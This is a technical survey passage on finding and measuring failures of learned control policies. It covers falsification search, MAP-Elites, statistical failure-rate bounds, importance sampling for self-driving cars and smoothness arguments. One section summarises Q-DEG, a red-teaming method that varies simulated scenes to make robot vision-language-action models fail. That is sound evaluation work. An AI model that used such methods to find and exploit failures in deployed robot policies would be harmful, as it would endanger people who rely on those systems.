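The last column matches the original random baseline. With the sensors off, the software counted a collision only when the calculated distance between two objects reached zero, so it missed many collisions in which that distance stopped just above zero. MORLOT ran with the sensors on. Even in simulation, the certainty of a failure depends on how it is detected.

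MORLOT stored what it learned in a table with one row per situation. Nineteen variables, most of them continuous, defined each situation, so MORLOT rarely encountered the same one twice and could learn very little. Giamattei and colleagues then tried a deep reinforcement learning agent, which replaces the table with a neural network, and gave it one requirement to break. It caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left turn, where it learned to bring the two vehicles closer together, as its reward encouraged, without making them collide. A margin can therefore mislead a search when reducing it does not lead towards a failure.

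### Searching with a cheaper stand-in for the policy

Shi and colleagues found that running the neural network took up 79 percent of the time in a search on their self-driving car. Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a simple formula during the search. For the car, the steering command became

0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272.

When the search finds a violation with this stand-in formula, Synthify reruns that case with the real network. If the real network passes, the tool adjusts the formula to match the network better and continues searching.

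A test on eight policies trained by reinforcement learning, with 440 to 1,200 neurons each, compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool. PSY-TaLiRo used simulated annealing, which makes small random changes and occasionally accepts a worse candidate to escape dead ends. Every search by Synthify found a violation, compared with 54.5 percent of PSY-TaLiRo's. On the five systems where both tools succeeded, Synthify took 2.6 seconds on average to find a violation and PSY-TaLiRo took 33.2.

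### Why an optimiser keeps finding the same failure

An optimiser that has found a deep failure tends to keep searching near it, because the margins there are the lowest it has found. A hundred reported failures may therefore all be versions of the same one. Searches can also keep violating the same parts of a requirement. In 50 searches on the self-driving car, PSY-TaLiRo found violations of the heading limits but none of the distance limits. Shi and colleagues reduced this problem by aiming each search at a single part of the requirement, usually chosen at random. Across the eight systems, Synthify found violations of 83.9 percent of the parts on average, compared with 35.3 percent for PSY-TaLiRo.

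Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of varied candidates rather than a single best one. The archive is a grid in which each cell holds the worst run of a particular type. The tester defines these types by what the policy did, whereas the bins of an envelope describe the conditions. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated spacecraft landing on a pad. The archive has 50 × 50 cells, with the horizontal position at first touchdown on one axis and the vertical speed on the other.

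The best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, repeatedly takes a test from the archive, changes it slightly, simulates the result and works out which cell the new run belongs to. It stores the run if the cell is empty or if the policy performs worse than in the run already there. A hard landing on the left of the pad therefore never replaces one on the right, and a mediocre test in a rare cell can lead to a serious failure a few changes later.

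Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests. MAP-Elites found up to 206 percent more failures than random search on the spacecraft, 30 percent more on a walking robot and up to 12 percent more on a taxi in a small grid world. It also filled 189 percent more cells with failures on the spacecraft, but the difference was not significant on the other two tasks. An archive gives variety only in the quantities that the tester chose for its axes. On the spacecraft, the failures MAP-Elites found began with more varied touchdowns than those from random search but ended in more similar positions.

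### Q-DEG: searching for failures of robot policies

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. It used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks. The LIBERO-Spatial part has ten tasks in which an arm must pick up an object identified by its position, such as the bowl next to the plate. VLAs succeed on almost all of the standard versions of these tasks.

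Q-DEG keeps the instruction fixed and varies the scene. The search space has 25 continuous dimensions: object positions, camera position and angle, light position, and the colours of the table and of reflections. CMA-ES generates settings in batches of eight. If a setting contradicts the instruction, for example by moving the bowl away from the plate, a repair step makes the smallest change that restores the relation. The VLA then attempts the task four times in each setting.

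The archive has 100 × 100 cells. Its axes come from the activity in the VLA's last layer before it chooses an action, compressed from thousands of numbers to two. Settings land in different cells if the network represents them differently, although the two axes keep only about half of the variation in the layer's activity.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two other methods, random sampling close to the standard scene and CMA-ES without an archive. Each had 3,200 attempts to spend, enough for 800 settings. All three found hundreds of settings in which the VLAs sometimes failed. Q-DEG's were the most varied in appearance, while those from plain CMA-ES clustered around a few configurations. On π₀.₅, the sturdiest of the three VLAs, Q-DEG also found the most. The researchers kept back a fifth of each method's settings and ran the original VLAs on them again. The failure rates were:

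| Settings | π₀-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 3.2% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Found by random sampling | 70.9% | 43.8% | 22.6% |
| Found by CMA-ES | 72.1% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| Found by Q-DEG | 45.2% | 52.8% | 62.0% |

The main result is the contrast with the standard tasks, since a score of 98 percent on LIBERO-Spatial is weak evidence of how a policy will perform on the same tasks with the camera and lights moved. Q-DEG's settings were harder than the other methods' only for π₀.₅. None of these percentages is a failure rate for the search space, because each method selected settings that had caused failures. Estimating that rate requires a method like importance sampling, which corrects for the selection.

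Training π₀.₅ on successful attempts from some of Q-DEG's settings cut its failure rate on the held-out settings from 62.0 to 18.2 percent, but its failure rate on the standard tasks rose from 1.6 to 4.4 percent.

Q-DEG's archive cannot serve as a map of where the policy fails, because a setting scores zero whether all four attempts fail or all four succeed. Zhao and colleagues wanted successful attempts to train on, so Q-DEG gives no credit to a setting where every attempt fails. If the policy's true failure rate in a setting is 90 percent, all four attempts fail 66 percent of the time, and the setting then gets the same score as one where the policy always succeeds. Within the failure region, the settings where the policy fails most often are therefore the most likely to be missed.

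In a further experiment, which sampled uniformly over the full range of every dimension, the VLAs failed consistently. In the same number of attempts, an average of 179 settings gave a mixture of success and failure for π₀.₅, compared with 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π₀-FAST. Failures fill much of this space, whereas falsification usually assumes they are rare. Q-DEG's scoring rule would hide most of these failures by scoring them as zero.

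Zhao and colleagues do not report how much of the archive their search filled. With 800 settings and 10,000 cells, it could have filled at most 8 percent. A cell may be empty because the search never reached it or because no scene produces that kind of activity in the network.

### What an unsuccessful search means

The main objection to falsification is that when a search finds no failure, the result doesn't show whether none exists or the optimiser missed one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the encounters in which they found no near-collision.

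Searches often miss failures even in systems that certainly have them. On three of the eight systems that Shi and colleagues tested, PSY-TaLiRo found no violation in 500 searches per system, with up to 100 rounds of changes per search. Synthify found a violation in every search on the same three systems. Shi and colleagues excluded seven other systems because they had never broken a requirement in earlier experiments, but their own results suggest that such a record may not mean a system is free of failures.

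One reply is to report, along with the result, the ranges searched, the optimiser, the number of simulations and the lowest margin found. The lowest margin is especially useful because it shows how close the search came to a failure. A search that reached 119.6 against a limit of 120 found no failure, but that is too close to the limit to call the car safe. The number of simulations is harder to interpret, because 15,000 random simulations missed an F-16 failure that better tools found at the first attempt.

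Testers can also plant known failures and count how many the search finds. In the experiments in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), simulated annealing found violations of the requirements in 55 to 90 percent of searches. If each search has a 55 percent chance of finding such a failure, five independent searches would all miss it 1.8 percent of the time (0.45⁵), so five searches that find nothing would be fairly good evidence that no failure of that kind exists.

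The calculation holds only if the unknown failures are as easy to find as the planted ones. PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in at least 96 percent of its searches on four of Shi and colleagues' systems and in none on three others, so the recovery rate on one system is almost no guide to the rate on another. It would be more convincing to plant failure regions of decreasing size in copies of the policy under evaluation and report the smallest that the search still finds. If the search then found nothing in the original policy, that would be evidence against failures above that size, at least for the shapes and places that the tester planted.

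The strongest reply is to use a search with a convergence bound, a guarantee of how close its result is to the lowest margin. Many guarantees are too weak for this. For example, the tree search in adaptive stress testing is certain to find the best sequence if the number of iterations grows without limit, but that doesn't show how close it is after 2,000 iterations. A bound for a finite search requires either an assumption about how quickly the margin can change between tested points or a proof that covers the points in between.

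Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) take the second route in *RampoNN*. Their tool groups possible behaviours by the branches that the control program takes, uses reachability analysis to discard groups that are provably safe, and runs falsification only on the rest. If it could discard every group, it would prove the system safe, subject to the accuracy of the physical model. Discarding groups also cut the time needed to find failures by up to 98 percent. However, Tsujio and colleagues tested the tool on a water tank and a car engine, whose conventional control programs have a limited number of branches. A ReLU network effectively has a branch for every pattern of active neurons, which is far too many to list.

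## The case for estimating how often the policy fails in use

Finding a failure does not show how often it will happen. A gust that makes the policy fail may occur every week or once in a thousand years, and most search methods do not distinguish between the two. Supporters of statistical testing assume that no policy is free of failures, and they think the evaluator should measure how often the policy fails under the conditions it will meet in use. The probability distribution of those conditions is called the operational profile. For HAP-ALPHA, it would describe how much time the aircraft spends at each speed and altitude, and how often it meets each kind of gust.

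Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this case for self-driving cars in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They argue that a fixed list of scenarios cannot show whether a car is safe enough, because a policy built on deep learning may behave differently each time it meets the same scenario. They also cite a study in which more than 90 percent of automated cars' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. A tester who focuses on extreme conditions could miss such crashes.

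Another advantage of random sampling is that its accuracy does not depend on the number of dimensions. A random sample of 300 runs supports the same statement about the failure rate whether the envelope has two dimensions or two thousand.

### What a clean record proves

Let r be the policy's failure rate, meaning the probability that it fails in a run drawn at random from the operational profile. As with random search, n independent runs all miss the failures with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on r, the evaluator asks how high r could be before a clean record became implausible, usually taken to mean a probability of 5 percent:

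(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a run of n passes would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so the evaluator can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower. After 300 tests with no failures, the limit is 3/300, or 1 percent. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

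Showing that a failure rate is very low takes an enormous number of tests. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which a single accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should therefore release the car only if it has fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a test, the company needs 300 million miles without an accident to be confident that the car meets this limit. A car exactly at the limit would still have a 37 percent chance of driving 100 million miles without an accident. A thousand cars averaging 30 miles per hour, day and night, would need almost 14 months to drive 300 million miles. If the company then retrained the policy, strictly speaking it would have to start again, because the results apply only to the old policy.

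Trials can also easily fail to be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 test flights, ten a day for 30 days, and the day's weather decides whether the policy passes. The flights then amount to about 30 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

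### What the bound allows

A policy can have a failure rate below 1 percent and still fail every time in some region, provided that region makes up less than 1 percent of the operational profile. The 300 runs may never have sampled it. If a region makes up exactly 1 percent of the profile, there is about a 5 percent chance that 300 random runs all miss it.

Such a region can also be large. Altitudes above 60,000 feet make up a quarter of HAP-ALPHA's altitude range, but suppose it spends only 0.5 percent of its time there. Even if the policy failed everywhere above 60,000 feet, 300 random runs would have a 22 percent chance of all passing. A grid would expose the failures. Larger samples shrink the regions that can go unnoticed but do not eliminate them, and 150 million simulations of one aircraft collision-avoidance controller missed some of its failures.

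A supporter of statistical testing can accept all this, since few accidents happen in a region the aircraft rarely enters. That answer suits a regulator concerned with the total number of accidents, but it is less reassuring to an operator who flies mostly above 60,000 feet.

### Importance sampling

An evaluator can test dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Write P(x) for the probability of condition x in the operational profile and Q(x) for its probability in the tests. Let c be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it passes. The estimate of the failure rate is

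r ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) cᵢ, where W(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

The weight W reduces the contribution of any failure that the evaluator made more likely.

Suppose one flight in 1,000 meets a strong gust, and the policy fails in 20 percent of those flights and in no others. Its true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. An evaluator who draws 1,000 flights from the profile has an 82 percent chance of seeing no failure at all. If the evaluator instead puts a strong gust in half of the flights, the weights are

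- 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for a flight with a strong gust;
- 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for a flight without one.

About 500 flights now have the gust, and about 100 of them fail. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, which is correct. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 flights to be as precise.

The method works this well only because the evaluator knew which condition was dangerous. If one flight without a strong gust also failed, the estimate would rise by 1.998/1,000, making it eleven times as high. When the evaluator guesses wrongly about where the failures are, the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high. If Q assigns a dangerous condition zero probability, the estimate leaves out the failures it causes.

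### Learning where to look from weaker policies

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a way to choose Q when failures are too rare to learn from. They tested two kinds of policy in simulation. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the body fell.

After about 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid policy failed about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who ran 100,000 random episodes would have a 40 percent chance of seeing no failures. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the evaluator would need to run more episodes than the policy was trained on.

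Uesato and colleagues trained a second network, the failure predictor, on records of the policy's failures from earlier in training, when it was weaker. The predictor took as inputs the starting condition, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure had added to the policy's actions, and it output the probability of failure. Training the predictor required no new episodes, because the policy's training run had already produced the data.

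To search for failures, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses from the profile and ran the policy only on the one the predictor rated most dangerous. They repeated this until the policy failed.

To estimate the failure rate, they drew conditions from the profile and ran each condition x with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure. A condition with a predicted probability of 0.25 had a 50 percent chance of being run, and one with 0.0001 had a 1 percent chance. They proved that the square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictor is accurate. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as f is never zero where failures can happen.

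| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor (median) | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

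The medians are over five policies of each kind, and "estimating the rate" means getting within a factor of three of the true value with 95 percent confidence. The gain was much smaller for estimation because a search needs only one failure, while an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion. With the time to train the predictor included, finding a failure was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, which is a smaller gain than the number of episodes suggests.

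A simpler method was to rerun the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For the humanoid, this method found a failure after a median of about 10,000 episodes. But one of the five policies had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed on others.

The predictor also helped choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved at different points in training. Random testing left 36 of them tied because none of those had failed. Testing with the predictor identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The last version was not the most reliable, because the failure rate rose and fell during training.

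This approach assumes that weaker policies fail in ways related to how the final policy fails. The predictor does not have to estimate the final policy's failure rate accurately, because if all its predictions are ten times too high, the ranking of conditions and the proportions in which it samples them stay the same. But if late training introduced a failure that no earlier version had, the predictor may rate the conditions that cause it as safe, and a limited number of tests will probably underestimate the failure rate.

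Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this. One of their safeguards is to run random testing alongside their own method and rely on the random results if they include several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. They could also check their estimates against millions of random episodes, but an evaluator with a slow simulator or a real aircraft cannot run that many. An outside evaluator may also lack the training records.

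### Self-driving cars

Driving is harder to sample because the danger comes from what other drivers do, moment by moment. The weight of a run is then a product over all its time steps,

W = Π P(uₜ | sₜ)/Q(uₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the traffic situation at step t and uₜ is what the surrounding vehicles do. If the tester alters every vehicle's behaviour at every step, these products vary so widely that a few runs dominate the estimate. If the surrounding traffic behaves naturally at a given step, the ratio for that step is 1, so it helps to interfere rarely.

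Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to decide when one nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly because almost all the training data contained no danger, so they removed every time step at which a crash was not a near-term possibility and joined up the rest. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

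On a simulated stretch of two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in 0.3 percent of runs with the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting to correct for this difference, the crash rate estimated from the trained traffic agreed with the one from natural traffic. Estimating the rate to within 30 percent took about 91,000 runs with the trained traffic and 190 million with natural traffic. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that natural traffic would require more than 20 million runs on each.

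Later work built this into a general traffic simulator, described in *TeraSim* (2025). *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a newer version of Autoware over about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The laps also exposed a fault that a list of scenarios would probably have missed. If another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to the car, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault.

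These results test importance sampling only weakly, because ordinary simulation would also reveal a car that crashes every 330 miles. The method matters most for a car about as safe as a human driver, where it depends on an assumption much like the one in the DeepMind study. The simulator identifies dangerous moves by using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. If a neural network fails in situations that a human driver would handle easily, nothing makes the simulator create those situations more often. The estimate remains unbiased in theory, but it may need far more runs than the evaluator expects.

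The crash rate also excludes any crash that begins with the car failing to detect something, because Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of the other vehicles instead of camera images.

### Small numbers of trials on real robots

Robotics researchers often have only 20 to 40 real trials, because a person has to reset the scene after each one. *Physical AI* points out that if two policies succeed in 60 and 70 percent of 20 trials each, the difference may be due only to chance. The standard exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, extends the reasoning of the zero-failure bound to any number of failures. With 95 percent confidence, it puts the first policy's success rate between 36 and 81 percent and the second's between 46 and 88 percent. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a failure rate of almost 14 percent.

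Intervals like these require the evaluator to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose an evaluator compares two policies after 20 trials each, finds no clear winner, runs 20 more and tests again. Each test is another chance to declare a winner by luck, so the risk of error is higher than the evaluator reports. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a sequential test to control this risk. After each pair of trials, the evaluator uses the two success counts to decide whether to declare one policy better or run another pair, up to a preset maximum. The decision rule keeps the total risk of a false result, across all possible stopping points, below a chosen level. The test needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

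Evaluators can also learn more from each trial by recording partial progress, such as whether the robot grasped the object. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that a sequential test comparing two policies on such scores needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than a fixed-size test. But the comparison shows only which policy is better, and both may be too unreliable to use.

An evaluator with many tasks can choose which to run next. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) fits a model that predicts each policy's results on each task, partly from the wording of the instruction. The method then selects the experiment expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most, allowing for the effort of changing the scene. On existing results from real and simulated robots, it estimated average performance with less effort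 than random selection, but was only marginally better at predicting the full spread of results, which matters more to an evaluator worried about occasional bad failures.

Another way to save real trials is to combine them with simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some conditions both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. The estimate is

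average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

For example, if the simulated scores average 0.80 and the real scores in the pairs are 0.10 lower than the simulated ones, the estimate is 0.70. The simulator can therefore be wrong without biasing the estimate, but it is useful only if its scores help predict real ones.

The method was tested on policies that pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulations, the width of the confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which saved about a quarter of the real trials otherwise needed for that precision. More simulations would have helped little, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. In another experiment, the correlation was close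 to zero and the method saved no real trials.

Reducing the number of real trials by this much is valuable when a policy fails in a tenth or a third of its attempts, but it does not make rare failures practical to measure. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 real trials without a failure, and cutting that by a quarter or a third still leaves at least 2,000.

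### Objections to the profile

Every figure in this approach depends on the operational profile, which somebody has to guess before the system enters service. Liu and colleagues built the profile from recordings of real traffic and adjusted it to match crash records. Their simulated drivers make human errors, such as failing to notice a neighbouring vehicle, and the researchers changed the frequencies of these errors until the simulated crashes resembled real ones in type and number. For each adjustment they assumed that crashes rise in proportion to errors. This is true only for small changes, so they repeated the process in rounds.

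After the adjustment, the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks because the adjustment was designed to produce it. The figures also cover only crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car.

An evaluator can also work out how much a wrong guess would matter. If no condition is more than k times as likely in use as in the tested profile, the failure rate in use is at most k times the tested rate. With 300 passes and k = 5, for example, the limit rises from 1 to 5 percent. With importance sampling, the evaluator can recalculate the estimate for a different profile without new runs. If strong gusts turn out to affect one flight in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the same 100 failures give a rate of 0.002. Neither calculation helps with a condition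 missing from the tests, since k is then infinite.

The profile also changes after testing. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lists shifts in conditions and open-ended variability among the problems learned policies face in use. For example, an airline may open a new route, a city may change its road layout, or other drivers may learn that automated cars always give way. The usual reply is to keep measuring in service and update the estimate. This works for minor failures that happen often, but an accident may be the first sign that a rare and serious failure has become more likely.

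A policy with a low average failure rate can also be unreliable in one region. Waymo, for instance, reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, but it paused its driverless freeway rides in November 2026 after several cars entered a construction closure. Evaluators can use stratified reporting, which divides the profile into parts, such as night driving or high-altitude flight, and gives a separate failure rate for each. The operator who flies mostly above 60,000 feet would then see the failure rate for those altitudes.

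Reporting a separate failure rate for each part of the envelope takes more tests. Showing a rate below 1 percent in each of 20 parts takes 300 passes per part, or 6,000 in total. To be 95 percent confident that all 20 statements are true, the evaluator needs about 600 per part, or 12,000. The parts have to be few and broad, because dividing every condition into intervals would make their number grow exponentially, as in a grid. Each rate is therefore still an average that can hide a higher rate in a smaller region. Stratified reporting also doesn't answer the other two objections, because the evaluator still has to guess how conditions are distributed within each part, and that distribution can still change.

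## Whether passing two tests says anything about the conditions between them

The five answers rest on different assumptions about the conditions between two passed tests. Evaluators who count bins assume that the policy behaves similarly throughout each bin, while supporters of proof want a bound on how quickly its behaviour can change. Statistical testers need neither, because they make no claim about any particular condition. Falsification needs the weaker assumption that neighbouring conditions have related margins, because otherwise an optimiser could not follow falling margins towards a failure.

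### A failure between eleven passed tests

ReLU networks compute continuous functions, but continuity alone tells an evaluator nothing about the gap between two tests. Take a policy with a single input x, a condition that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the correct action is zero throughout, and any other action counts as a failure. Three neurons are enough to build a policy that fails only in a narrow strip:

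b(x) = 100 × [ ReLU(x − 0.54) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.56) ].

Below 0.54 all three neurons are off and the output is zero. Above 0.54 the first neuron raises the output, which reaches 1 at 0.55. The second neuron then lowers it to zero at 0.56, and beyond that the three terms cancel. The result is a bump 0.02 wide. Schilling and Zimmermann's network used the same combination of neurons to recognise a line number.

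Eleven evenly spaced tests, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, all pass with exactly the right output. They also activate all three neurons, so neuron coverage is 100 percent. Eleven random tests would have about a 20 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹¹) of hitting the bump, and a 95 percent chance would take 149. A grid is certain to hit the bump once its spacing is below 0.02, which takes 52 tests, but the evaluator would have to know the bump's width to choose that spacing.

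Nobody trained this network, so it shows only that such failures are possible. How often training produces them is a question for experiments.

### What smoothness buys

An evaluator can close the gap with a bound on how fast the margin changes. Suppose that for any two operating points p and q,

|m(p) − m(q)| ≤ L × (distance between p and q).

The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. If a test passes with margin m, the margin cannot reach zero anywhere closer than m/L, so the pass clears every point within that radius. Two tests a distance h apart clear the whole line between them if their radii overlap, which happens when

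m₁ + m₂ > L × h.

Suppose HAP-ALPHA passes a gust test with a margin of 0.3 g at 9 metres per second and 0.2 g at 11. If the margin can change by at most 0.2 g per metre per second, L × h is 0.4 g over the 2 metres per second between the tests. The two margins add up to 0.5 g, which is more than L × h, so the aircraft passes at every speed in between. If the margin can change by 0.3 g per metre per second, L × h is 0.6 g, and the two tests no longer show that the aircraft passes at every speed between them.

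The number of tests needed rises quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose there are five conditions, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with L = 10 and a margin of at least 0.5 in every test. Each pass then guarantees that the policy also passes everywhere within a distance of 0.05. The evaluator divides the envelope into small cubes of side s and tests the centre of each. The corners of a cube are s√5/2 from its centre, which must be no more than 0.05, so s can be at most 0.0447. That requires 23 cells per axis, or 23⁵ = 6,436,343 tests, which would take more than ten weeks of simulation at one run per second.

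The number of tests depends heavily on L:

| L | Radius cleared by a margin of 0.5 | Cells per axis | Tests in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 243 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 23 | about 6.4 million |
| 100 | 0.005 | 224 | about 560 billion |

The evaluator needs smaller cubes where a test passes with a smaller margin. The margin shrinks to zero close to a failure region, and so does the radius, so no finite number of tests can verify the envelope all the way to that region's edge.

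The evaluator also needs a value for L. Measuring how much the margin changes from one test to the next gives only a lower limit on L, because the steepest change may lie between tests. In the bump example, the output is zero at all eleven tests, so the estimated slope is zero, but the true maximum slope is 100.

Calculating L from the network's weights gives a valid but often loose bound. Adding the slopes of the bump's three terms gives 100 + 200 + 100 = 400, four times the true value. In five dimensions, overestimating L by a factor of four multiplies the number of tests by about a thousand. Verification tools can tighten the bound, but using them already involves doing part of a proof.

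Developers can also use smoothness to train policies. The 2025 paper *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* approximates with a linear formula how a system's motion and reward change around one training condition, and uses that formula to generate training data for nearby conditions. The method depends on the system changing smoothly with the conditions, as the systems in the paper's experiments do.

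### What happens when the loop runs

The bound has to hold for the margin of a whole run, and small differences can grow as the policy and the machine act on each other. Suppose two runs start slightly apart and the difference grows by 10 percent per step. After 100 steps it is about 14,000 times as large (1.1¹⁰⁰). If the margin changes in proportion to that difference, L is also about 14,000, and a test passed with a margin of 0.5 guarantees passes only within a radius of less than 0.00004. This is a worst case, since few systems amplify every difference at every step, but the bound has to allow for it unless someone can rule it out.

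Good feedback shrinks the difference instead. At 10 percent per step, less than a thirty-thousandth of it remains after 100 steps. A condition that lasts for the whole run, such as extra mass, adds a new difference at every step, but if the loop shrinks existing differences by 10 percent per step, the total never exceeds ten times what one step adds. With 10 percent growth, the total would reach about 138,000 times that amount after 100 steps.

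A pass therefore says most about its neighbours when the loop is strongly stable, which is why stability margins served flight-control engineers well.

Switches cause a different problem because they can make the outcome jump, and no finite L can bound a jump. For example, a robot's gripper either catches the rim of a cup or slips off it, and a controller may move to its next phase once speed passes a threshold. Two runs that start almost identically can end up on opposite sides of such a switch. An input that jumps, such as an angle that goes from 180 to −180 degrees, can have the same effect.

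Continuity can even cause a policy to fail between two tests it passes. Suppose a car passes both tests by steering left around an obstacle slightly to its right and right around one slightly to its left. If the policy and the car's motion are both continuous, gradually changing the obstacle's position from one test to the other also gradually shifts the car's path from one side of the obstacle to the other. At some position in between, the car hits the obstacle unless it brakes.

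Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, study a related problem, in which the same motor command has opposite effects in different conditions. They note that averaging two control laws, each correct in its own condition, can produce one that is useless in both. Their method generates some of the policy's weights from an estimate of the current condition. In conditions held back from training, it outperformed ordinary training on randomly varied conditions by an average of 58.1 percent. Some of their test systems reverse or swap the controls, while others vary only ordinary quantities such as gravity, so this average does not isolate the effect of the reversals.

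### The J-turn study

In a J-turn, a car accelerates in reverse, spins 180 degrees and drives on in the same direction, now facing forwards. *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025) used language models to tune a controller for this stunt in the CARLA simulator, revising its commands after each attempt. Attempts started from identical states, and with a sedan, 90.11 percent of them ended within 10 degrees of a 180-degree turn.

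In November 2026, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, reported what happened when they ran the controller, now called G-Maneuver, once at every point of a grid with six axes:

- the weather (clear, cloudy, fog or rain), which sets the road's friction;
- the wait between placing the car in the scene and starting, from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds;
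- the reverse speed at which the car begins to steer, from 6 to 18 metres per second;
- the change of heading at which it begins to counter-steer, from 75 to 105 degrees;
- day or night;
- how long the run continues after the manoeuvre.

A trial was accepted if the car turned to within 10 degrees of a half turn while the controller was active and had almost stopped rotating and sliding by the end. Of the 1,152 trials, 215 met the first condition and 195 (16.9 percent) met both.

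Most of the fall from 90.11 to 16.9 percent is little evidence about conditions between passed tests. Azdam and colleagues had tuned the controller in one set of conditions, so most of the grid lay outside the conditions in which they had seen it pass. Two of the axes, the steering speed and the counter-steering angle, are also settings of the policy. Changing them produces a different policy, so the grid contains twelve policies.

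Acceptance for these twelve versions ranged from 0 to 56.2 percent, with the best version passing 54 of its 96 trials. Every version failed all its trials with the shortest wait, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Excluding those 24 trials, the best version passed 54 of 72, or 75 percent. A large part of the fall in acceptance therefore comes from averaging over badly tuned versions and from starting too early.

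G-Maneuver is also a tuned schedule, with a fixed command for each of five phases and rules for switching between them. It cannot undo a switch that comes too late, whereas a network that acts at every step could correct a small error before it grew. The study is therefore weak evidence about how such networks behave between tested conditions.

The simulator is another source of doubt, because it produced sideways accelerations of up to about 4.9 g, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt. In two low-speed J-turns, in a region where the simulator predicted success, a real car turned through 179.3 and 170.7 degrees.

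One result does look like an interpolation failure:

| Weather | Friction | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.60 | 22.6% |
| Fog | 0.85 | 4.9% |
| Clear or cloudy | 0.90 | 20.1% |

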